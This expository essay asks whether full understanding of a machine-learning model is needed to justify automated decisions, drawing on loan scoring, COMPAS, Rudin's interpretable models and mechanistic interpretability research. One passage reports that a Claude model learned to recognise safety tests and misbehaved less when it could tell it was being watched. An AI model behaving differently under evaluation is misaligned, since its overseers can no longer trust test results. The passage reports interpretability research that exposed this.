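# Whether full understanding of an algorithm is needed to justify automated decisions

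## What it is to understand an algorithm and to justify a decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by an algorithm, or by a human relying largely on an algorithm's recommendation. Banks, parole boards, hospitals and welfare offices rely on such decisions. Many of the algorithms come from machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from past cases, and some are so complex that not even their builders can follow how the facts of a case lead to the result. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can justify an automated decision without fully understanding the algorithm, and about what could replace full understanding. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "understand" and "justify" in several senses.

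### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units. The network estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank rejects anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant with an income of 900 euros a month, a stable job and two recent defaults. Her score is 0.8, and the bank rejects her.

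If she asks why, the bank could reply that the algorithm's output was "no". Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, liken that reply to telling a child "because I said so", which appeals to authority and gives no insight. But the bank might know much more than the output.

The bank might know every calculation that produced the 0.8. It might know only the few factors that mattered. In the example, her score starts from a baseline of 0.4, the low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1. It might know the network's error rates over thousands of past borrowers, but nothing about her case. Or it might have good reasons for refusing her. Perhaps her debts exceed 45 percent of her income, the limit in the bank's lending policy, which is meant to keep people out of debt they cannot afford.

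A bank can have any one of these without the rest. It may have a full printout of the calculations and still be unable to name a single factor that affected the result. It may know that the defaults weighed most without having checked how often people with two defaults repay. A network that errs in one case out of ten may have erred in hers. The debt limit would be a good reason to refuse her even if the network had arrived at 0.8 on absurd grounds.

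### How a model becomes opaque

The network is trained on labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, writes these examples as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). For the bank, each xᵢ lists what it knew about a past borrower (income, debts, payment history) and each yᵢ records whether that person repaid. A learning procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps, so that its outputs for these borrowers move closer to the recorded outcomes. When the fit is good enough, the bank applies the network to people who were not in the training set.

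A model's size is one obstacle to following it. Zerilli describes a small network for parole decisions that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner and passes them through layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has about 1,400 adjustable numbers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes models with millions of interdependent values. Their interdependence is the harder obstacle. In a linear model each factor adds its own fixed amount, so an extra 100 euros of income lowers everyone's score equally. In a neural network the effect of income can depend on the defaults, the job and everything else in the file, so a low income might count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another.

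Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity in machine learning distinguishes complexity from two more familiar causes of opacity. Firms and states keep some algorithms secret, and most people lack the training to read code. A court order or an auditor with access can deal with secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for missing training, but neither remedy helps much when even the expert can't follow how a network works. The refused applicant probably faces all three obstacles, whereas the bank, if it built the network itself, faces only complexity. The dispute over justification is mainly about complexity, so an opaque model here means one whose route from input to output no person can follow, even with full access.

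### Three grades of access

Zerilli sorts models by how fully a person can know their workings. A model is fathomable if someone can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the result. Simple linear regression is the standard example. Tajouri and colleagues give a credit score of this type that multiplies income, credit history and recent defaults by one number each and adds the results, which a loan officer could do by hand. Computer scientists call such models interpretable.

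Next come models that are intelligible without being fathomable. A person can inspect them piece by piece but cannot hold the whole in mind. Zerilli's examples include long lists of rules and random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Anyone can check a single tree, and what defeats the reader is memory and patience. (Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, which random forests lack, so the border of this grade is rougher than the definition suggests.)

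Deep neural networks are only tractable, which is the lowest grade. Every model is tractable, because every model is a closed set of operations that a computer can carry out. Anyone with the weights could recompute the applicant's 0.8 exactly. Nothing in even the most complex network is hidden, so Zerilli, borrowing from David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, calls it a "mathematical glass box".

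Full access to a system may still not explain its decisions to the person inspecting it. Suppose the bank gives the applicant all its weights and instructions for combining them. She can confirm that the arithmetic is right, but she can't tell whether her defaults mattered more than her income, because the influence of each runs through many weights and depends on the rest of her file. Zerilli compares such systems to the phenomena that the psychologist David Marr described in 1977, made up of many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If that is right, any account of the network short enough to understand will leave something out. Zerilli also includes human beings in this class.

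Researchers disagree about whether the printout counts as an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that it does. On one classic account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. If we replace one of the laws with a hundred smaller ones that jointly entail it, we can still deduce the event, though the deduction is harder to follow. They conclude that complexity can keep people from understanding an explanation without making it any less of an explanation. Besold and Uckelman hold that what counts as an explanation depends on the person asking. "Because it reflects light of such a wavelength" explains to a physics class why a car is red, but is useless to someone who wants to know why the owner chose that colour. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question and enables the hearer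 to act in a more informed way.

Whoever is right about the word, the loan officer and the applicant cannot judge the refusal from the printout, so it is more useful to distinguish the properties that an explanation of a model can have. A complete explanation covers all the workings that produced an output. A partial explanation leaves out most of them and gives some factors or a simplified pattern. A faithful explanation describes what the model really computed, whether or not it is complete. The four figures for income, defaults, job and baseline are a partial explanation. Whether they are also faithful depends on how the bank obtained them, since the usual methods calculate them after the model has produced its output. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that people who call for explainable AI are in effect asking for everyday explanations of this partial sort.

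### Explaining a decision and justifying it

If the bank finds out which factors drove the score, it can explain the refusal but may still have no justification for it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an explanation on which an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 percent towards the rejection. That explanation might be accurate, but it would give the applicant an argument for a discrimination case.

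Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, for which someone acts, from normative reasons (also called justifying reasons), which count in favour of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a justifying reason for it. If she is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax can then be a good policy that she adopted for a bad reason, and an inquiry into her motives would not settle whether to keep it.

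The entry adds a complication with the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, his belief in it explains the killing, and nothing justifies the killing, since she was faithful. Something similar happens if the two defaults in the applicant's file belong to another person with the same name. The record of the defaults explains the score, and a loan officer who relied on it would have the supposed defaults as a motivating reason. But there is no justifying reason, because the applicant never defaulted, and even the most exact account of the network's arithmetic would not reveal that.

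Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, apply the distinction to algorithms. They hold that explaining an algorithm's decision means giving its motivating reasons, while justifying the decision requires only justifying reasons. But *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* doubts that an opaque model has motivating reasons, since it is unclear how its internal states could amount to taking anything as a reason. For a model, then, it is safer to take "motivating reason" to mean only whatever consideration in fact led to the output. Górski draws a similar distinction from the philosophy of science, between how a scientist came upon a hypothesis and how the evidence supports it. On this view, explaining a model's internal logic is like describing how the scientist came upon the hypothesis, whereas a refused applicant needs the reasoning that supports the refusal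 under legal and social norms.

### Three senses of justification

The word "justified" covers three different things in the loan case. The refusal may be justified in that good reasons favour it, even if nobody at the bank has ever thought of them. Someone may be able to assess whether it is justified, which requires information about the decision and knowledge of what prudent and lawful lending looks like. And someone may be able to show the applicant, or a court, that it is justified.

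Arguments about full understanding often conflate these. Whether the refusal is correct seems not to depend on how much anyone understands, because the debt limit favours refusal whether or not anyone can read the network. To tell that the refusal is correct, an official must understand something, though that might be the applicant's finances rather than the network. When Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of reasons is often enough, he means enough to assess a decision, and he says that such an explanation may reveal that the decision is bad.

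Showing that a decision is justified is harder to define. Tajouri and colleagues measure a justification partly by whether its recipient comes to accept the decision. This reflects part of what a refused applicant wants, but applicants can be persuaded to accept a bad refusal or stubbornly reject a sound one. Showing that a decision is justified therefore has to mean giving good reasons that people can understand. Philosophers who call for justifiability roughly mean that it should be possible to show, with such reasons, that a decision is correct.

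In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, a paper about medical decisions, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) draw a related distinction between kinds of justification. A belief is epistemically justified if a reliable process produced it or the evidence supports it well. An action is normatively justified if it meets the relevant standards, such as moral ones. Justification can also be interpersonal. The authors grant that an AI system may be demonstrably reliable about the facts but argue that questions of justification remain. They remain in the loan case because the network supplies at most a well-founded belief that the applicant has an 80 percent chance of defaulting. Somebody at the bank chose the threshold for too much risk, and understanding the network's weights, however well, would not show whether that choice was fair.

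### Whose understanding, and of what

Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the builders of a system ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while the people it judges ask whether it treats them fairly and what they could do differently next time. The answers also differ, as sample explanations by Tajouri and colleagues show. In one example, developers learn that the model is good at ranking risky applicants above safe ones (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but has a high rate of false negatives among people under 30 with low, stable incomes. An auditor learns that the score fell on the wrong side of a threshold in regulatory guidelines. The applicant learns that another 100 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan.

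An official who bases a decision on an algorithm, such as a loan officer who signs a refusal, has to answer for it. *Deep opacity and AI (2025)* traces the whole demand for explainable AI to this responsibility. It argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision want reasons as well as causes, and that the humans who use a system must be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, usually gets less. Górski complains that consumers receive either too little, such as a notice that a "black box" was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no explanation of how these apply to the consumer's situation. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that decision subjects need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works. The public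 also has a stake because it must decide whether to permit such systems at all, and it can hardly do that from explanations of individual decisions.

The requirement that "the algorithm must be understood" is incomplete unless it specifies who must understand it. An applicant might reasonably rely on an auditor's understanding, as patients rely on a pharmacologist's. But if a network is only tractable, there may be no expert who understands it.

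The phrase "statistical understanding" is also ambiguous. It can mean knowing how a model performs over many cases, especially its error rates, or knowing which correlations it has learned. Zerilli cites a medical system that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia received more aggressive treatment. Error rates would not have exposed the problem, since asthmatics in the records did recover well, and a model that relied on this would have scored well. A doctor who knew of the correlation could have seen the danger in treating asthmatics as low-risk patients. But no one can tell from a list of learned correlations how often the model is right, and Zerilli concedes that some correlations resist explanation even when everyone can see them.

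The two meanings support different arguments. Knowledge of error rates supports the claim that a good record is enough to justify a model's decisions, however the model works. Knowledge of learned correlations supports the claim that people need to know which factors a model relies on, which is already a partial understanding of how it works. The term "statistical-level understanding" applies only to knowledge of error rates.

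Some writers hold that a person must be able to follow the whole model for its decisions to be justified, at least when the stakes are high. Zerilli accepts an explanation in terms of reasons, and others accept a measured record of success. Babic and colleagues ask for reasons that show the decision to be correct, however the model reached it, as do Muralidharan and Savulescu in *All you need is…. justification* (2026). *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that decisions must be explainable and that AI should be kept out of roles in which it largely replaces human decision-making. Other arguments start from what the bank owes the applicant it refused.

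## The view that the whole model must be understood

In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, published a report on artificial intelligence. It concluded that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that some uses of deep neural networks might therefore have to wait until someone found a way to explain the networks' decisions. By that standard the bank in the loan example could not refuse anyone a loan because of its network's score, however good the network's record.

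The best reason to take the word "full" strictly is that a shorter explanation can leave out flaws in the model. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that her income and her two defaults produced most of the score. The network might still use her postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, or treat a missing phone number as a sign of fraud. The bank can test for these flaws because someone has thought of them, but it cannot test for a flaw that nobody has thought of, and error rates will not reveal such a flaw if the records of past borrowers share it. Only a person who has gone through the whole model can rule such flaws out. On this view, the refusal might still be correct, but nobody at the bank is justified in saying so.

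The applicant herself does not need to examine the model. In his 2019 guide to AI ethics for the Alan Turing Institute, David Leslie accepts that the people affected need short explanations in plain language, but he wants these to be traceable to a technical account of the model's logic. Without that account, the bank's remark about the two defaults would be an unchecked claim about the network. Leslie is less strict than the Lords. He tells public bodies to choose interpretable models where they can, and to plan carefully how they will explain any opaque model they use instead.

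### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal to begin with. Her argument appears in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which a journal published in 2019. It starts from the usual way of explaining such a model, which is to build a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first one's outputs. (LIME, a popular method, does this separately for each case.)

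A simple stand-in cannot match the original network everywhere. If it did, the bank could use the stand-in instead, and an interpretable model would have been available all along. A stand-in that agrees with the network in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such explanations, and therefore cannot use them as a reason to trust the opaque model.

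A stand-in model can also produce the right outputs from the wrong factors. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal record, which correlate with it. If so, a stand-in could predict the scores well and still yield the explanation that a man is high-risk because he is black, even though the original model does not use race as a factor.

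Other explanations are accurate but give too little information to be useful. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which marks the parts of a photograph that affect a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might think it explained why the network gave the correct answer.

Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read directly. For data in tables this usually means a model with few factors, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Her group's CORELS algorithm produced one from Florida records that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

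- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

The rule predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge could apply it from memory and see at once that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges who use COMPAS do not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks get one entry in a hundred wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error.

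The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer found it. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Searches of this kind are hard in general, though the Florida one took less than a minute. Rudin lists other reasons why firms avoid them, including a shortage of trained analysts and the difficulty of making money from three lines that anyone can copy. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a companion statement of her position, most people who use machine learning never even try to build an interpretable model.

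Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds for simplified copies of the whole network, which cannot be right everywhere, but an incomplete statement about the network need not be such a copy. "Without the two defaults, the network would have accepted you" leaves out nearly everything about the network, yet the bank can check whether it is exactly true by running the file again with the defaults deleted. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish total from partial interpretations and, separately, approximative from isomorphic ones. Rudin's argument counts against the approximative kind. She also objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from one person to the next, and that knowing it does not help an official weigh facts outside the file. These limits make such statements less useful, but not false. The argument for completeness therefore has to rest on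 the danger of flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

### The asthma rule

The standard example of such a flaw is the medical system that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia. In the 1990s an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86, meaning an 86% chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.77. A third model, which learned explicit rules from the same records, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

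Doctors on the project traced the rule to hospitals' more aggressive treatment of asthmatics, who were usually sent straight to intensive care. Yao, Chae and Yatskar (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Interpretability* that a hospital using such a model to decide whom to treat would withhold the care that had made asthmatics look safe. The project team decided against the neural network because it had probably picked up the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had picked up.

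Rich Caruana, who had trained that network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each, to build a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact and a few terms for pairs of facts. It scored about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest at 0.85. Asthma lowered the predicted risk again, and so did a history of chest pain. Because each fact had its own term, a doctor could see the asthma effect and remove it without changing the rest of the model.

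The doctors in this story needed to know only the direction of the asthma effect in the model and a fact about hospitals that no account of the model contains. The story is nevertheless often told as proof that people must understand the whole model. Anyone who suspected the problem could also have found it in the neural network by changing the asthma entry in a few hundred files and watching the predictions. Rudin herself allows that a partial explanation can be enough to catch this sort of error. She describes a network for reading x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of machine. She writes that either an interpretable model or an opaque model with an explanation attached would have exposed this.

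Defenders of full understanding can answer that nobody had suspected asthma. The doctors noticed the rule because the rules were visible, and the chest-pain effect was found the same way. This is a good reply, but it supports a demand to see the effect of every factor, not to follow every calculation. The two demands are nearly the same in Caruana's model, where each factor acts mostly through its own curve, but they differ in a deep network. There, asthma might lower the predicted risk for some patients and raise it for others, so a list of average effects could hide the danger.

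Fully understanding an algorithm is also not enough to justify its decisions. Yao and colleagues ask their students whether an algorithm is interpretable if it admits a patient when a coin lands heads and sends the patient home when it lands tails. Everyone can follow every step, but that doesn't justify sending a patient home.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

If a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, meeting the demand for full understanding takes little more than the effort of building the simple model. Many people assume that it also means giving up accuracy. In a teaching module on algorithms in medicine, Yao and colleagues state as a rule that more accurate models are less likely to be interpretable. Rudin calls a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables whose columns are meaningful by themselves, such as income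 or the number of defaults.

Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair notes and cable records from the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came when the researchers read the results, noticed errors in the data and tried again, which required a model they could read.

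Rudin also reports that the three-rule list does about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, with similar rates of both kinds of error. This is a weaker test than it looks because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a short public list can replace a long secret questionnaire, but not how the list would compare with a neural network. For that, she relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods performed about equally well.

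Broader comparisons mostly support her. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting medical outcomes. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no difference in performance on average. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven additive models, relatives of the one Caruana used, against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* a network called TabPFN, trained on millions of artificial tables, that beat the best earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Interpretable models may therefore not continue to perform about as well as the alternatives on tabular data. A loan officer can also hardly hold in mind an additive model with dozens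 of curves, which in Zerilli's terms is closer to intelligible than to fathomable.

Images and text differ from data such as loan files. A loan file contains perhaps twenty facts, each of which bears on repayment. A photograph contains millions of pixel values, none of which means anything alone, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Her group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a typical wing or head. A person can see which parts the network matched, but nobody can follow the other neural network that computes the resemblance, so even this design falls short of full understanding.

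Babic and colleagues add that a simple model that performs as well as a given complex one can be very hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. Such a model is more likely to exist if a few well-chosen quantities can replace the raw data. Often they can, but someone has to find them. The lack of a simple alternative is most worrying for the large models that now process text and images.

Rudin's policy proposals would still allow some opaque models. She suggests that the law forbid them for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, firms that introduce an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule might lead the bank to give up its network, but a hospital could keep an opaque x-ray reader if no interpretable model performed nearly as well. Rudin has never found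 a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, but she does not rule one out. Her proposals are more lenient than the Lords' recommendation, which makes no exception for opaque systems that have no interpretable equivalent.

### Working out a small network

When only a large network can do a task well, people who insist on full understanding must hope that researchers will work out what the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by recovering the algorithm from the trained network's weights.

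Their best-known complete success involves modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because nine plus five is fourteen, and subtracting twelve leaves two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that they had trained to do this with a prime number p in place of twelve. Given a and b, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

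The network's method turned out to be geometrical. It converts a and b into rotations around a circle, through angles wa and wb, where w is a multiple of 2π/p. It then combines the two rotations with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

For each possible answer c, it rotates back by the angle wc and scores the result by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. The network does this for several values of w and adds up the scores. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by examining the weights and by testing whether performance changed as expected when they deleted parts of the calculation. They could then also show that the rotation method grows gradually throughout training, which explained why such networks first memorise the examples and much later, seemingly all at once, start to get new sums right.

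The success does not carry over even to other networks trained on the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that some of these networks learn a different algorithm, which its discoverers named "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. A bank that retrained its model every year might have to start the analysis over each time.

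The size of the largest network anyone has fully understood depends on the standard used. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had more than 100,000 weights, but a single regular pattern accounted for most of what it did. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers, as test cases for full understanding. The largest that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32. The biggest networks in the collection are about the size of Zerilli's small parole network, and *AlgZoo* states that, by its own demanding standard, the field is not close to fully understanding them. ARC's researchers expect that networks with a few hundred numbers will have to become easy to understand before people can hope to understand models with billions.

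### Tracing a large one

Researchers settle for a partial understanding of large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million units, called features, which are active only rarely and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and calculated how strongly each affected the others. They then dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand to produce a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Researchers call such a chain of steps a circuit.

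In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the diagram describes the replacement model, it is open to Rudin's objection to stand-ins, and the researchers treat it only as a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

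That is good evidence for a partial account, but the researchers acknowledge that it is far from complete. Their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so they fill the gaps with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also take as given the layers that move information from one word to another. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. A welfare claim with its supporting letters could run to thousands of words.

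Researchers can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because nobody had corrected for the huge number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with neural networks. Several popular methods, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do. An intervention like the Sacramento test partly guards against the problem, but most of the explanations a bank could buy come without one.

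Another approach is to train networks that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each unit connects to few others. Leo Gao, who worked on the project, compares these models with earlier work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay of December 2025. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. The sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity, and a person can often understand the circuit in a day. But neurons picked at random from the same models are much harder to interpret, and every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can devise. His next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1,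 a language model from 2018. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes a "long path" from there to the company's most powerful models.

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), in which Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early signs of tangled neurons. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remain mysterious. (He counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately.) He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers can study a network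 directly, without a replacement model, but they would still have to find out how all the neurons combine to produce a particular decision.

### What the research teams now aim for

Full understanding used to be the declared goal of leading groups in this field, but Google DeepMind's team gave it up in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team was disappointed by ambitious work, including its own, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. One obstacle is an approximation error in the replacement models that shows no sign of going away. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, so the experiment does not reveal what the disabled part was doing. The paper adds that work on networks designed to be interpretable has made some progress, but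 that these networks show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most advanced models.

The team also argues that people can do useful work without full understanding. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0 percent of tests but had become good at recognising them. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one that resembled a test and one that did not, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers exposed a misleading result while knowing very little about how the model worked. The example has limited relevance to justifying automated decisions, because finding one fault in a model is easier than showing that a decision about a person contains none.

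Anthropic's team changed direction later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main focus had long been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", and that over the past year it had turned towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons have more to do with urgency than with doubt that full understanding is possible. For instance, models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Neither team claims to have shown that full understanding is impossible. DeepMind's team says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment, and Gao still thinks the goal is worth a large bet, while admitting that it may be unattainable.

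A commenter on Gao's essay gives a reason to think that humans cannot fully understand a large model, even if full understanding means only that a person, given enough time, can answer any particular question about it. To be certain of an answer, the person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which requires going through the whole model. A large model contains more detail than a human mind can hold. If only a survey of the whole model can rule out unsuspected flaws, as in the argument for completeness at the beginning of this section, then no human can rule them out.

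### Giving up the model or asking for less

A bank that scores applicants from tabular data can usually meet the demand for full understanding without giving up much, and Rudin is right that it has a poor excuse for not trying. A hospital that wants a network to read scans, or a welfare office that wants a language model to assess claimants' letters, cannot meet it at present. Each must either give up the opaque model or accept a lower standard of understanding.

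The Lords committee chose the first course and accepted the delay. If the network reads scans better than the available doctors, the delay will lead to more missed diagnoses. Erasmus and colleagues also find the usual reasoning for the strict view peculiar. According to that reasoning, greater accuracy requires complexity, complexity prevents understanding, and without understanding nobody can tell whether a system deserves trust. The most accurate systems would then be the ones nobody can trust, though accuracy should surely count in a system's favour. A defender of the strict view can reply that a measured success rate covers only cases like those in the test, as the pneumonia records show. But that is a reason to protect against particular kinds of failure, and a complete account of the model may not be the only way to do so.

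Those who take the second course and keep the network must specify which facts about it a person still has to know under the lower standard, or what else could serve the purpose that understanding was meant to serve. Babic and colleagues describe the problem in similar terms, saying that simplified explanations made after the fact do not work, interpretable models do not scale, and large opaque models are spreading anyway.

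## The view that an explanation in terms of reasons is enough

A bank that keeps its network could try to give the network's reasons for a refusal, much as a loan officer would give her own. Zerilli argues in a January 2022 article in *Philosophy of Science* that such an explanation often lets a person assess whether a decision is justified, even if it leaves out nearly all of the system's workings and no fuller account backs it up. For this to work, he says, the explanation must take roughly the form people use to explain their actions, citing what someone believed and wanted, and it must predict what the system does.

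For the refused applicant, the explanation might be that the network "believed" people with low incomes and two recent defaults rarely repay, that she fits this description, and that the network's task was to pick out people who would not repay. Someone who knows what prudent and lawful lending looks like still has to judge whether these reasons are good enough to make the refusal right. Zerilli calls such accounts "justifying explanations" only because they purport to justify the decision.

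Rudin and Leslie think that simple explanations are deficient without complete and faithful ones to support them. Zerilli replies that they are criticising these explanations for having the normal form of a justification. He limits his argument to assessing the decisions of networks that, like the bank's, are trained on labelled examples. An engineer who wants to repair such a network may need to know much more.

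### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Zerilli takes his idea of a reason from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a person predicts a chess computer's behavior by using the laws of physics to work out how electrons will flow through its parts after each key press. This method works for anything made of matter, but here it would take absurdly long. From the design stance, the person predicts from how the machine is supposed to work, which for a chess computer means following its program. Dennett remarks that nobody would use fundamental physics to predict a chainsaw if they had a diagram of its moving parts. A chess computer's program, however, may run to millions of lines.

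A person playing against a chess computer can take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. The player can then list the legal moves, perhaps 20 or 30, rank them from best to worst, and expect the computer to choose one of the top four. This prediction is rough, but it takes little effort and rules out most of the moves.

The same assumptions explain the move afterwards. If the computer moved its knight because that move ranked above all the others, a skilled chess player can judge whether the move was good. A printout of the program's calculations would be more accurate but less helpful to the player.

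Zerilli thinks something about the computer plays the part that a belief plays when people interpret one another. He doesn't claim that the computer literally has beliefs, but he doesn't regard the word as a mere figure of speech either. If attributing beliefs to the computer makes it easier to predict, he thinks the attribution needs no further support. Taking the intentional stance towards an alarm clock adds little, because anyone can predict the clock from its design. The stance is most useful for things too complex to follow, such as deep neural networks.

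### Why reasons might suffice

Zerilli thinks that when a network takes over the work of a parole board, the norms that apply to the board should normally apply to the network too. Board members explain a decision by saying what they believed about the prisoner and what they were trying to achieve, and they are not expected to describe what happened in their brains. No one can follow the brain step by step either, so he sees little sense in holding the network to a radically different standard without a special reason. Others dispute the comparison with human decision-makers, but only part of his case depends on it. He also argues that short, predictive explanations would be good enough for assessing decisions even if no human had ever done the job.

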